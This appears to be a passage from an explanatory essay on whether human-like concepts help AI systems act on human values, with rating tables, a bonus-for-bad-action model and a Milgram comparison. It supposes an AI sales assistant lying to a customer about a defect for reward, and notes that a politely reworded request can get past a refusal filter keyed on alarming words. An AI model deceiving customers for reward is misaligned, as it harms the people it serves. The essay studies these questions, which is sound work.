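| Value | Average rating, human similarities | Bad choices in 1,000, human similarities | Average rating, similarities by length | Bad choices in 1,000, similarities by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 85.4 | 3 | 51.1 | 430 |
| Morality | 71.3 | 18 | 51.6 | 438 |
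| Honesty | 71.9 | 75 | 47.9 | 547 |
| Loyalty | 59.6 | 266 | 39.4 | 641 |
| Compassion | 57.5 | 410 | 39.6 | 562 |

A bad choice is an action that people rated below 50 out of 100. Many choices for compassion were still bad even with human similarity judgments, possibly because few of the available actions were compassionate.

In simulations, programs whose representations fell below a certain level of agreement with human ones did worse than a method that learned about each action separately. A program that wrongly represents two actions as similar will apply what it learns about one to the other.

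The effect was much weaker when nine large language models made the choices themselves. How closely a model's similarities matched human ones correlated at only 0.1 with the average rating of its choices. Most of the models chose a bad action less than once per run on average, so there was little room for improvement. The ratings also came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all the actions were adapted from a single collection of examples about justice.

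### From noisy pictures to temptation

Of these experiments, only the one by Wynn and colleagues used judgements about human values. It didn't test whether the programs would still act well when acting badly earned more reward, because they got more reward for choosing actions that people rated highly.

Suppose a program could also earn a bonus m for a bad action. If it simply adds the bonus to the predicted rating, it will choose the bad action when

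ŷ(bad) + m > ŷ(good)

If a program predicts a rating of 20 for a lie and 80 for the truth, it will lie for any bonus above 60. A program with poorer representations might wrongly predict 50 for the lie, and would then lie for any bonus above 30. Human-like representations can therefore make a system harder to corrupt by helping it predict more accurately how bad an action is. But even with accurate predictions, a large enough bonus will make the program lie.

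Recognising things despite noise and resisting temptation are different abilities. A robust classifier still recognises an object when noise in the picture obscures it. An official who takes a bribe usually knows it is a bribe. Similarly, the sales assistant has information about the defect when it tells a customer there isn't one.

Robust perception can still help when a model fails to act on a value because it didn't recognise that the value applied. A model that refuses requests because they contain alarming words resembles an image classifier that relies on texture, and a politely worded request for the same help might get past it. A model that recognises the overall purpose of a request would be harder to fool in this way. It would also have to base its response on that purpose when pressure from the user or the company, or the chance of a high score, favoured a different response.

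To separate a learning rule's effect on knowledge of people's ratings from its effect on choices, researchers could give several networks the same knowledge of the ratings and then gradually raise the bonus for bad actions. If networks trained by different rules predicted the ratings equally well but began choosing bad actions at different bonus sizes, the rule would be affecting how strongly a value guides choice. Researchers could test infant-like training or human-like similarities in the same way.

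None of these features guarantees resistance to pressure. The men in Milgram's first experiment had human brains, concepts and childhoods, and most of them still obeyed to the end. A network that exactly matched people in all these respects would probably obey about as often.
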